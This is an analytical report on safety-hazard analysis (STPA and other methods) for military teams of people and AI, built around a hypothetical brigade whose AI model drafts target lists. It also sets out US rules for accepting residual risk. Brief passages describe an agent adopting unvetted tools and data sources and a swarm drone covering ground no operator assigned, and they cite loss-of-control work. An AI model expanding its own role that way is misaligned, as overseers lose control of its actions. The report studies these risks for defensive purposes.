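| Given when it should not be | **UCA-1:** The commander approves an engagement when a protected site, such as a school, is at the aim point. | H-1 |
| Withheld when needed | **UCA-2:** The commander does not approve an engagement when an enemy launcher is firing on friendly troops and no civilians are near it. | H-3 |
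| Too early, too late or out of order | **UCA-3:** The commander approves an engagement after the target has moved. | H-1, H-3 |
| Stopped too soon or left in force too long | **UCA-4:** The commander leaves a standing approval in force after friendly troops enter the area. | H-2 |

UCA-3 can lead to two hazards because the launcher can fire again elsewhere and somebody else may now be at the aim point.

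Each entry states the true situation, and analysts consider the commander's beliefs in the next step. If UCA-1 read "when the commander wrongly thinks the school is a barracks", analysts would have settled on one explanation and might miss others, such as a commander who knew about the school but entered the wrong grid reference.

Analysts also keep an entry when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method. The brigade's legal adviser might well notice the school, but might also be asleep or reading the same record. A full analysis would repeat the table for every other command, including "cancel engagement" and the assistant's database queries. It would also consider an approval that names the right target but too large a weapon, which Leveson and Thomas treat as a form of the first kind.

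### Step 4: loss scenarios

Analysts explain an unsafe control action by working backwards from it to its causes. Leveson and Thomas list four general causes: the controller breaks down, it follows a poor decision rule, another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. A process model can be wrong because feedback was false, late or never designed into the system, or because the controller misread or ignored it. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adds errors in procedures, documents and spoken instructions.

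#### Approving a strike on a school (UCA-1)

The building is a school, but the commander's process model says that it is a barracks. Analysts can find several routes to that mistake.

The site database describes the building as a barracks, which was true when someone made the entry six years ago but is no longer true. The assistant copies the description into the target list without the date. When the targeting officer checks the list against the database, the descriptions match because the assistant copied one from the other.

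**The list displays an inference as an observation.** The recognition model labels two buses in the yard "troop transport" with 62% confidence. Because the building is recorded as a barracks, the assistant writes "troops are using the building". The list shows this conclusion in the same column and typeface as sensor data. The officer counts two sources, although the second depends on the first.

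**Missing feedback.** After an earlier strike on another building listed in the same part of the database, the drone filmed a collapsed roof and the battery reported the target destroyed. Nobody had the job of finding out what the building had been used for. If it was also no longer a barracks, the staff missed a warning that the database was out of date.

Every part in these scenarios works as intended. The database returns what it holds, the recognition model stays within its specified error rate, and the officer follows the checking procedure.

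#### Leaving a standing approval in force (UCA-4)

Suppose the commander has authorised the battery to fire on any launcher detected in a wood until 18:00. At 15:20 a friendly company pursuing the enemy drives into the wood.

The company reports its position every ten minutes. At 30 km/h it can travel 5 km between reports, so the map may still show it well outside the wood. Its recorded position is out of date after a few minutes, whereas the building's record took years to become so.

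The commander can also mistake an inference for an observation. When the company's radio stops transmitting, the assistant shows the company at its planned position, with the same symbol it uses for reported positions. To the commander, the company appears to be reporting normally from a safe distance.

Finally, feedback may be missing after the commander acts. At 15:25 the commander learns where the company is and cancels the approval, but jamming blocks the message. No procedure requires the battery to acknowledge a cancellation. The commander's screen shows the approval as cancelled, while the battery's still shows it as live. The commander's decision was correct, so analysts who looked only for bad decisions would miss this scenario. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw of this type, in which a controller assumes its last command worked because nothing indicates otherwise.

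#### An example from missile defence

Ordinary software settings can contribute to a hazard. In the fictional interceptor system that Pereira and colleagues describe, the fire-control software sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track. Operators can set tracks to expire after a period without radar contact, after the predicted time of impact or after a confirmed intercept. If they deselect all three options, tracks never expire, and someone who then enters "weapons free" by mistake will enable firing even if there is no missile in the sky.

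No component has failed in this example. The written specification required an "active" track but did not make clear what "active" meant, and the analysts found out only by interviewing the developers. Until analysts investigate in this way, an unsafe control action is a hypothesis and may turn out to be impossible.

### Turning causes into testable constraints

The scenarios point to more specific constraints than "take care to identify the target". That instruction would not help the brigade much, because nobody can test whether the staff have met it.

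| Constraint | Prevents | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| **C-1:** Nobody may approve a strike on a building unless someone has confirmed its use within the past 30 days. | UCA-1 | Insert records with older dates and see whether the software blocks them all. |
| **C-2:** Every approval needs a source that is independent of the recognition model, the assistant and the site database. | UCA-1 | Plant a false target that only those three support and see whether anyone approves it. |
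| **C-3:** The list must give the source and time of every statement and mark inferences as inferences. | UCA-1, UCA-4 | Feed in uncertain reports and count how many lose their qualifications. |
| **C-4:** For a vehicle, the last sighting must be no more than five minutes old when the rocket lands. | UCA-3 | Replay past engagements and measure the age of each sighting. |
| **C-5:** A standing approval lapses when friendly troops come within a set distance or stop reporting their position. | UCA-4 | Simulate a company that enters the area, then one that falls silent. |
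| **C-6:** The battery must acknowledge a cancellation within 30 seconds. If it does not, the commander must treat the approval as live and use another channel. | UCA-4 | Block the message during an exercise. |

The numbers here are invented. STPA can show that a limit is necessary, but its value must come from measurements or a judgement about acceptable risk. The handbook's example of an aircraft braking system requires braking within "TBD seconds" of landing.

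Setting a number can expose problems in the procedure. Suppose the targeting officer needs four minutes to review an entry, the commander two to approve it and the battery three to aim, and the rocket flies for one minute. Even if the entry reaches the officer at once, the sighting is ten minutes old at impact, so C-4 would block every strike on a vehicle, and the staff would probably switch the rule off. The brigade could make the rule workable by having a drone look again just before launch, so that the sighting is little more than a minute old at impact.

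### A constraint that causes another loss

C-2 protects civilians by requiring an independent source, but finding one takes time. Suppose a launcher fires on friendly troops every six minutes and a second drone needs 15 minutes to reach it. If the commander waits for the drone, the launcher can fire twice more. The constraint that prevents UCA-1 has then caused UCA-2, and soldiers may die as a result. The US Air Force made a similar trade-off in 2003 when it barred Patriot units from firing without permission.

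Analysts can reduce the conflict by considering the constraint's purpose, which is to catch errors that the model, the assistant and the database share. A second drone can do this, but so can an artillery-locating radar, which tracks rockets in flight and calculates where they came from without using any of those three. The brigade could therefore accept a fresh radar track as the independent source for a launcher that is firing, without waiting for a second drone. It could still require the drone for a parked lorry that has not fired, since waiting usually does less harm there.

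A launcher that fired once and then drove away is a harder case. The radar shows only where it was, and the recognition model's label is the only evidence of where it is now. If the commander waits, the launcher may fire on troops from a new position, but if the commander approves the strike, the rocket may hit a different lorry. No wording of C-2 removes both risks, so someone with the authority to accept one of them has to do so.

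### Adapting the method to AI

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft and power plants. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tests it on three AI systems: a linear model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The paper finds that STPA's four steps still apply but need changes to deal with opaque models, autonomy and complex outputs, and that the extent of these changes depends on the type of AI.

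If the brigade's recognition model has forty possible labels, analysts can consider what would happen if each one were wrong. The assistant can write anything, so they cannot go through every possible output, but they can look for kinds of error, such as a missing target, an unsupported statement, an omitted "possibly" or a misleading order of priority.

The assistant's process model is also hard to examine. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the variable that records whether an aircraft has landed. Nobody can read a language model's representation of a building as directly, so constraints such as C-2 and C-3 apply to the assistant's inputs and outputs.

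*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner et al., 2022) takes a similar approach to an uncrewed aircraft that joins a crewed one in formation. A neural network flies the uncrewed aircraft, and a separate system checks every command. If a command would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted area, that system substitutes the closest command that would not. The designers can then enforce those limits without understanding the network's reasoning. But these limits are geometric, so software can check them by calculating positions and distances. A brigade could use a similar filter to block any aim point on a list of protected sites, but the filter would not protect a school missing from the list. The analysis also covers only a hypothetical daytime test flight, with a safety pilot on board and almost no other traffic.

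People and machines can also interpret an order differently. McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, expect misinterpreted information to cause most accidents and mission failures, but present no data on this. They therefore add the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and transfers of authority to the control loop. For the brigade, this adds "hand over command" as a control action. At a shift change, the outgoing commander might forget to mention the standing approval for the wood, and the incoming commander could not withdraw it without knowing about it.

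Analysts have also begun to apply STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a constraint that safeguards must match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. This is a sensible goal, and constraints at this level are meant to be general. But testing it requires deciding how to measure those capabilities, and the measurements can be out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model.

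### Limits of the method

#### No probabilities

STPA is qualitative, so it can show that the commander might strike a school because of an old record, but not whether this would happen once in a hundred strikes or once in a million. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, putting deaths before delay, but this doesn't help them rank the brigade's many scenarios that involve deaths. To decide whether a 15-minute delay is worthwhile, the commander needs to know how often the recognition model mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher, which has to come from tests or operational records.

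*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) criticises the US military's risk matrix because its users overlook hazards they cannot quantify. Staff can use STPA to find the hazards and then estimate those they can measure.

#### Dependence on the analysts

Leveson and Thomas say that their four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, but even if they are, analysts still have to think of the contexts in which an action would be unsafe. An analyst who has never heard of a barracks becoming a school may not write UCA-1. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) accepts that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard.

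The results also depend on an accurate control structure. One copied from the organisation chart will leave out informal contacts, such as an analyst's telephone calls to the corps. Mutuel therefore recommends an analysis team that includes operators, trainers, engineers and maintenance staff, with an experienced facilitator, and asks its members to question their assumptions.

Such people are scarce. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that analysts need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Leveson complains that many published comparisons are unfair to STPA because inexperienced teams carried it out badly. That may be true, but a brigade's own staff would probably be inexperienced too.

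#### Time

The number of scenarios grows quickly. If the brigade has 15 control actions, the four kinds of unsafe control action give 60 cases. If each case has two contexts and each context has five possible causes, the analysts have 600 scenarios to investigate. Leveson argues that STPA costs less than the older methods, especially after training, but it can still be slow. For the insulin system alone, Rismani and colleagues held monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months, whereas the Pentagon can adopt a new commercial model in days.

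Analysts do not have to restart the analysis for every update. Pereira and colleagues revised their diagrams and worksheets to cover what had changed. This works well when engineers know what a change affects, but a new language model may behave differently on any of its tasks.

A language model could also do some of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes such a tool and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The brigade faces a further danger if the same model drafts both the target list and the hazard analysis, because it may overlook the same things in both.

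#### A control structure that changes

STPA models a particular arrangement of controllers, which war can disrupt, for example when a headquarters loses its link to the battery or a deputy takes command. Analysts can prepare for the likely cases by modelling each one separately. Teams whose members share decisions are harder to model, because a standard control structure puts one controller above another. Slides from INCOSE describe research that extends hazard analysis to such collaboration, based on 101 interactions between people and machines in the aerospace literature.

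An AI system can also change its own part of the structure while operating. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) divides such changes into four types. The brigade examples are hypothetical.

| Type | What the system may change | Example in the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Things that do not affect safety | The assistant reformats its weather summary. |
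| I | It chooses among options that designers have shown to be safe in all conditions. | The assistant switches between two tested layouts for the target list. |
| II | It chooses among fixed options that are safe only in certain conditions, which it must check first. | The assistant accepts radar tracks as an independent source after checking that the radar link works. |
| III | It adopts options that nobody defined, or could show to be safe, in advance. | An agent finds a new database and starts ranking targets with it. |

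Analysts can examine the options in the first three rows before the system enters service. For Type III, someone or something has to assess each change during operation, when the staff have the least time. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory can easily be Type III. The brigade could restrict it to databases that the analysts have already examined, but then it could not find a warning in a system that nobody had thought to include.

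## Which other systems methods have been proposed, and do they find hazards that older methods miss?

STPA can leave analysts with hundreds of scenarios, and its diagrams are better suited to teams in which one controller directs another than to teams that share decisions. Other systems methods start with, for example, the messages that pass between a person and a machine, or the tasks that either could do. Their developers have published more demonstrations than tests, so there is less evidence of how much the methods add than of how they work.

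### Messages between two decision loops

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat a person and an AI system as two OODA loops that run side by side, often at very different speeds. They draw both loops, mark every arrow that leads from one party's action to the other's observation, and use each arrow as a unit of analysis. "Left shifting" means doing this early in development, when a design is still easy to change.

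For each arrow, analysts first consider whether the person uses the machine's output as its designer intended, or misuses, abuses or ignores it. They then go through six properties of that output. The examples here apply these properties to the hypothetical brigade headquarters.

| Property | Question | Example in the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable for this kind of input? | The recognition model labels lorries well in summer but badly in snow. |
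| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | It labels most buses "troop transport". |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Two officers make the same request and get different target lists. |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? | A slightly different camera angle turns a lorry into a launcher. |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | The list displays 62% and 98% detections in the same way. |
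| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually near the limits of the design? | In light smoke the model misses every vehicle instead of a few. |

The worked example is an invented air traffic control system, not a combat team. An AI system recommends where to fit a request for an unplanned landing into the queue. The idea came from an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

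One possible failure is that the system displays a recommendation the controller cannot understand in time. Larwood and colleagues trace this failure back to two causes: unusual data near the edge of what the designers planned for, and a recommended sequence that keeps changing. Tracing it forward to its effects, they find that, depending on the person, the controller might start ignoring the system (under-reliance) or might follow its advice without understanding it (automation bias).

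The brigade could have a similar problem. Its targeting officer needs four minutes to review an entry. If the assistant re-ranks the list every ten seconds, and the model's confidence in a lorry fluctuates around the listing threshold, the entry could appear and disappear up to 12 times during one review. A common remedy is *hysteresis*, which means setting a higher threshold for joining the list than for staying on it. For example, a lorry might join the list above 60% confidence and leave it only below 40%.

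An STPA team could also identify the flickering list as a feedback problem, but someone would have to think of it, and the six questions make that more likely. However, an analyst who examines only messages between people and machines may never look at the intelligence agency that failed to update a record. Larwood and colleagues intend their method to supplement ordinary safety engineering and do not claim that it covers everything.

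### Tasks and who could do them

*Interdependence analysis* comes from the design of human-robot teams. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) adapts it for the US Navy office that certifies weapons as safe.

Analysts break an activity into tasks and list the capacities that each task requires. They then colour a table to show how well each team member could supply each capacity. Green means the member can supply it, yellow that the member is less than perfectly reliable, orange that the member can contribute but not do enough alone, and red that the member cannot help. Finally, they work out how members could support one another. Such support requires each member to be observable, predictable and directable, meaning that the others can see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next and change its course.

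The result is a map of the ways to complete the work, with requirements for the interface. Suppose one of the brigade's tasks is to confirm what a building is used for today. The assistant is red because it can only repeat the database. The targeting officer is orange, and the drone crew is green. The table shows that nobody can do the task if jamming grounds the drone. An STPA control structure shows who directs the drone crew, but not who could replace them.

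Nagy and Miller's example is a truck that carries two robots to a drop-off point, from which the robots deliver packages. The user's screen shows where each robot is and where it will go next. The user can take manual control, check the recipient by eye, cancel the delivery or replace the machine-learning recognition with a conventional method.

Nagy and Miller also address a problem with Navy rules, which require a close check of the code for any software function rated critical. This check is impractical for machine learning, so they propose adding human involvement to lower the function's criticality rating enough that it no longer needs the check.

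The weakest part of the proposal is that a function could get a lower rating as soon as somebody has a button for approving its output, even though the risk would hardly change if that person sees only the same faulty record as the software. Evaluators could justify the lower rating by planting errors and counting how many the person catches, but the table's colours are subjective judgements and cannot replace that count.

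### Lists of causes

Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School (not the Johnson who criticised AI in the OODA loop) built a taxonomy of what can go wrong in *tactical decision aids*, software that helps crews decide whether to fire. Her method analyses individual causes of failure and produces a checklist.

Nagy and Miller reprint Johnson's list of 31 root causes. It covers faults in training data, validation, algorithms and operational data, as well as situations too fast or complex for the team, misplaced trust, operator error and enemy attack. They pair each cause with at least 15 functions of a weapon, such as navigation and target identification, which gives at least 465 combinations to examine. In one example, someone labels a turning point as 1,500 feet high when it is 1,500 metres high. The weapon would then navigate as if the ground were about 3,400 feet lower than it is, and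 would probably fly into it.

Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, sort the remedies into four kinds. Inherently safe design removes a danger, for example by not connecting the brigade's assistant to the battery. A safety reserve might be a wider margin around protected sites. A safe failure might be a target list that goes blank when its data are old. Procedural safeguards, such as a second check, operate during the mission.

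They also recommend that the level of automation depend on the time available. If a crew has only seconds, an effective defence may require the machine to make more of the decision. But that leaves less for a person to check, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute. Commanders who want automation to increase when time is short therefore have to decide beforehand which extra mistakes they would tolerate.

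A checklist helps inexperienced analysts most, because it lists causes they have never encountered. It is less useful for finding combinations of causes. Johnson's list has separate entries for "error in the operational data" and "overreliance", but the brigade strikes the school only if both the database is wrong and the officer has nothing else to check it against. The study drew on published research, discussions with experts and analysis of possible missions. It is good evidence that these failures are plausible, but not of how often they happen.

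### The make-up of the whole team

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, in the Australian Army Journal, covers teams that contain many machines. Its case study is the Australian Army's "hyper-teaming" project, in which people work with swarms and other robots in the air and on the ground, mainly to gather intelligence. The analysis starts from the team's composition, communications and goals.

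The people and machines in a combat team do not have quite the same goals. A commander might want drones to search a valley thoroughly without alarming the villagers, but the drones' software needs a number to maximise, such as square kilometres photographed per hour. The article therefore calls the team's goals "aligned" instead of shared, and makes defining them part of the safety work.

The composition of a swarm also matters. If each drone maps its own patch and one crashes, that patch goes unmapped. A "self-healing" swarm divides the patch among the remaining drones, which completes the map but may send a drone over ground that no operator assigned to it. Larger teams also have many more relationships to examine, with 10 pairs among five members and 190 among twenty.

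Two other proposals are closer to design principles than to methods for finding hazards. The writer Nassim Taleb calls something *antifragile* if it improves when it suffers shocks, whereas a resilient thing only survives them. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) applies the idea to headquarters that use AI. In the brigade, this could mean that the staff respond to one wrongly labelled flour lorry by correcting the database, retraining the model and changing the checking procedure. But the staff must first notice the error, and some errors kill people before anyone can learn from them. Exercises are a safer source of shocks, provided they resemble the war.

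Pfaff proposes "cognitive fit" in *From Reliability to Fit*, which draws on Boyd, modern cognitive science and risk management. The paper treats thinking as distributed across people and machines, and aims to design command structures that preserve human judgement. A buyer would therefore consider who will use the software as well as how reliable it is. Two brigades could own the same accurate detector, but it would fit only the one whose analysts know the district and can question its labels, not the one staffed by newcomers who cannot. Fit is harder to put in a contract than accuracy because it changes whenever the staff does.

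### Has anyone joined comprehension, acceptance and management?

No published proposal appears to combine the comprehension, acceptance and management of risk in human-machine combat teams into one named framework, but two proposals cover part of this subject.

The first proposal is *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre. It links work on risk management, safety practice and regulation. According to the webinar, doctrine, training, equipment and personnel currently each contribute to risk separately, with only loose checks between disciplines. It proposes assessing a "composite risk" for how a unit will use the system, with STPA as the common method so that the different specialists can work at the same time.

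That would connect comprehension with management, and new fielding requirements could give whoever accepts the risk something definite to judge. But the proposal is still a plan, and its guidance and pilot missions have yet to be developed. It also assumes that AI capabilities will grow in a "semi-static" way. This may suit an aircraft that gets occasional software updates, but it poorly describes an office that can receive a new language model within days of its release.

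The second proposal tries to account for the team in the risk calculation. Analysts often express risk as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) adds a factor for "socio-technical alignment", with a value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 means that the AI system, the operators and the organisation work well together, which reduces the risk, while a value above 1 means that they work badly together, which increases it. Analysts would estimate the factor from, for example, the system's transparency, the operators' competence and trust, and the organisation's safety culture.

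The example is civilian software that predicts whether hydrogen leaking during a ship's refuelling will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Adding a monitor and an input check lowers the risk calculated with the usual expression. The extra factor lets analysts account for operators who have not been trained to use these additions.

A commander could find such a number useful, but its scale may not go high enough. In the fault-tree example, a shared faulty record raised the chance of striking the school fivefold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. Multiplying the original figure by the worst possible alignment score would give only 1 in 50. Flehmig and colleagues also do not settle how to combine the technical, human and organisational scores, so two careful teams could rate the same headquarters differently.

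### STPA against the usual plan for a flight test

The most detailed comparison of methods here comes from *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), an MIT thesis by a US Air Force major. It examines a test in which software flew an aircraft as the wingman of a crewed one, with a safety pilot on board. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School had written the usual safety plan. Montes wrote a second plan using an extended version of STPA, and read the students' list of safety measures only after finishing it.

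| | Usual plan | STPA-based plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes examined | 3 causes | 392 unsafe control actions |
| Safety measures missing from the other plan | 1 | 28 of its 46 preventive procedures, plus others |
| Length | 23 pages | 32 pages |

Some of the additional findings are problems that a search for broken parts would miss. For example, to set the wingman's height below the leader, a pilot had to type one more digit than on similar equipment. A pilot who forgot the extra digit would get a tenth of the intended separation, such as 50 feet instead of 500. Montes added a rule that one pilot must read the number aloud to the other.

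The leader's cockpit also gave no clear sign that the wingman had received a command. The leader would feel the button move and might assume the wingman was obeying. Montes noted that the problem would matter in service as well as in the test, and that the Air Force's usual problem reports were unlikely to cover it because no component had failed.

The students' plan included one measure that Montes missed, a minimum height of 5,000 feet above the ground. Montes had set limits above sea level, which protect an aircraft less well near mountains.

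STPA did better in the comparison, but its advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. The 392 unsafe control actions are not directly comparable with the three causes, because one broad cause can cover dozens of specific commands. Montes also began with four hazards, including flying too close to the ground and leaving the test area, while the students considered only a mid-air collision. Some of the extra measures may come from this longer list of hazards, which planners could also have used with the old method.

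The two analyses also took different amounts of time. Montes spent 60 hours, 40 of them identifying and tabulating unsafe control actions, and estimated that a practised team with good tools could do the whole job in about 40. Nobody knows what the students would have found with another 50 hours. The usual plan was also not a formal hazard analysis such as a fault tree, so the result is weak evidence about whether STPA would outperform one.

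Montes did the STPA work alone, so the study cannot show whether a second analyst would have found most of the same 28 procedures or a largely different set. That is a serious gap because the method depends so much on the people using it. The plan was also written only for comparison, so no flight could show whether its extra rules prevented anything. It did not give the test an overall risk level, a problem that the later MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* addresses.

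#### What the testers thought

Montes then gave both plans to flight-test professionals and surveyed them. Twelve volunteered and eight finished. When asked to choose between the plans, seven of the eight found the STPA-based plan more informative, seven found it easier to put into practice, and six found it easier to understand. The three students who took part had helped to write the usual plan, but none of them preferred it on any question.

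Montes calculated that the two seven-to-one results were statistically significant, but the test used is only approximate with so few testers. An exact calculation gives about a 7% chance of a split at least that uneven if testers had no real preference, above the usual 5% limit. The testers also knew that Montes had written one of the plans, and had just heard Montes give an hour's briefing on its method.

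The testers' written comments are more useful than the votes. Testers liked that they could trace each safety measure to a hazard, and some said that the usual method encourages planners to copy old documents. They also warned that STPA takes longer, produces so much material that a large project could be hard to navigate, and needs managers to maintain common definitions and databases. Doubts that STPA would be easy to put into practice came from the more experienced testers.

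### When a new method changes the rating

Before a mission, air forces use *operational risk management* to weigh hazards against benefits and decide how to proceed. Vasiliadis and Dokas extended this method with STPA and a related technique for finding early warning signs. They compared the original and extended methods in a simulation, presented in 2026 in *Operationalizing Meaningful Human Control in MUM-T* (manned-unmanned teaming).

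The simulations covered three formations. In the first, a human mission commander led four aircraft, with an AI system leading the second pair. The second had eight aircraft and an AI deputy commander. The third was the same eight-aircraft formation after the human commander had become unable to command.

| Rating | Ordinary method | STPA-based method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
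| Low risk (green) | 58.3% | 32.4% | −25.9 |
| Medium risk (amber) | 29.2% | 42.6% | +13.4 |
| High risk (red) | 12.5% | 25.0% | +12.5 |

The text of the slides does not give the number of scenarios or the scoring rules. The smallest total that produces all six percentages is 216 scenarios. If that is the total, the green group shrank from 126 missions to 70, and the red group grew from 27 to 54. The slides also report 43 "False Green" scenarios, meaning missions that look safe but are not, which does not match the green group's fall of 56.

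Vasiliadis and Dokas describe the doubling of red ratings as twice the "detection rate", but the percentages show only that the two methods disagree, not that the additional missions were dangerous. A method that moved the same number of missions to higher ratings at random would produce the same table.

To find out which ratings are right, researchers would have to compare them with outcomes. They could fly every mission many times in a simulator and count how often aircraft come dangerously close. If this happened in 10% of flights for the missions that moved out of green, and in 1% for those that stayed there, the new method would have identified missions that are more dangerous. If the rate were 1% in both groups, the method would only have made commanders more cautious, and they might cancel useful missions or learn to ignore red ratings.

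The scoring rules also matter, because if the new method adds points whenever an AI system leads part of a formation, it will rate those formations as riskier whatever happens in flight. The simulator has to be independent of the ratings, since it would tend to confirm them if it were built on the same assumptions.

Real flights would provide better evidence but take much longer. If an accident happens once in 10,000 flights, 56 flights would almost certainly produce none. An air force could learn faster from near misses, such as lost data links and breaches of minimum separation, if crews report them.

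The ordinary method may well underestimate the risks of mixed formations, since air forces developed it for human crews. The simulation results are a reason to check this, and they show which missions to check first.

### Evidence from combat systems

These studies used invented systems, prototypes or simulations. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) analysed the system least like current equipment, an imagined combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence. Such work can identify dangers before anyone builds the system, but nobody can yet compare the predictions with experience.

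STPA is more closely connected to real weapons, through Pereira and colleagues' work on US missile defence and the MIT thesis on the loss of the Tornado. But the published missile-defence example is fictional, and the analyst in the thesis already knew how the accident had happened. Explaining a known accident is much easier than identifying it beforehand among hundreds of possible accidents.

A fairer test would give several teams the same number of hours and only the documents that existed before the 2003 war. Some teams would use STPA and others a fault tree. Judges who did not know which method each team had used could then count how many hazard lists included an aircraft that looked like an anti-radiation missile, a silent transponder and a crew without a wider air picture. They would also count the listed hazards that never led to an incident, because a team could include these three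 just by listing every hazard it could think of.

Even a perfect score at finding hazards would not show that a method prevents accidents, because armed forces do not always act on the hazards they find. For example, the Army's tests had already revealed that Patriot misclassified aircraft.

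## Who accepts the remaining risk, and on what grounds?

Nobody can remove every hazard from a combat team, so someone has to decide whether the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is worth taking. The US Army, for example, took the Patriot missile system to war in 2003 despite problems found in testing. Armed forces have rules about who makes this decision, and in the United States it depends on how staff rate the risk.

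### The American risk matrix

US programmes rate hazards with the standard MIL-STD-882. The current edition, 882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), as amended by the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), or Change 1. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard through design. If they cannot, they reduce the risk and rate the remaining risk by severity and probability.

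*Severity* is the harm that could result. A death or a loss of $10 million or more is Catastrophic. A permanent partial disability is Critical, an injury that causes a lost workday is Marginal, and anything less is Negligible. No category is higher than Catastrophic, so a strike that kills 150 people gets the same severity as one that kills a single person.

*Probability* has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards that no longer exist. The odds below are examples from an optional appendix, and a programme may use others if it documents them.

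| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

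The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), specifies who accepts risks at each rating. The program manager accepts Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the level of the program executive officer, who oversees several programs, and High risks go to the service's top acquisition executive. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

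Program managers therefore have a reason to prefer a Medium rating. They answer for cost and schedule, and with a Medium rating they can accept the risk themselves.

Local rules can also change the outcome. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for its Arnold test complex, treats Serious software risks as High. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had listed 62 gaps in the standard itself, and that the Pentagon could revise, replace or cancel it.

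### When is software merely "influential"?

The Department of Defense concedes that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine, so for software the standard uses severity and the amount of control the software has. The table covers software whose errors could kill.

| Category | What the software does | What the programme must analyse, besides testing | Rating if it skips this work |
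|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nobody can safely step in | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture, design | Serious |
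| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | Requirements, architecture | Medium |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety information | Nothing | None |

In the hypothetical brigade headquarters, the assistant drafts a target list, an officer reviews it, and the commander approves each strike. The assistant's developers could argue that it is Influential because it only informs people. That classification would require less analysis, and if they skipped the analysis, the program manager could accept the resulting Medium risk. If the assistant were in Category 2 and they skipped the analysis, the decision to accept the risk would go to the service's acquisition executive.

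A strict reading of the standard does not support this argument. Under the standard, Influential software supplies "safety-related" information, a term used only for Marginal or Negligible harm, and choosing the wrong target can kill people. But the standard also has an entry for Influential software with Catastrophic consequences, so a programme can find support for either reading.

Category 3 would suit the assistant better, but only if the brigade had several independent safeguards. An officer who checks the list against the database that the assistant used is not an independent safeguard, because both rely on the same data.

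The categories also depend on what people are able to do rather than what they usually do. If the targeting officer catches only one wrong entry in twenty, the commander receives 95% of the assistant's mistakes. The assistant would still be classified as advisory, although in practice it would be choosing most of the targets. Evaluators could avoid this by basing the category on the share of planted errors that staff catch.

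### One hazard with three ratings

One of the brigade's hazards is a live approval to fire on a protected site. Suppose the cause is an out-of-date record, such as the one that still lists the school as a barracks. The severity is Catastrophic because people could die.

To estimate the probability, suppose 1 in 200 buildings on the target list has changed to civilian use without anyone updating its record. The rating then depends on how many of these errors the staff catch.

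| Assumption about the checks | Chance per strike on a building | Probability level | Rating | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers see only the old record and catch nothing | 1 in 200 | Occasional | High | Acquisition executive |
| One check misses 1 error in 10 | 1 in 2,000 | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer |
| Two independent checks each miss 1 error in 100 | 1 in 2 million | Improbable | Medium | Program manager |

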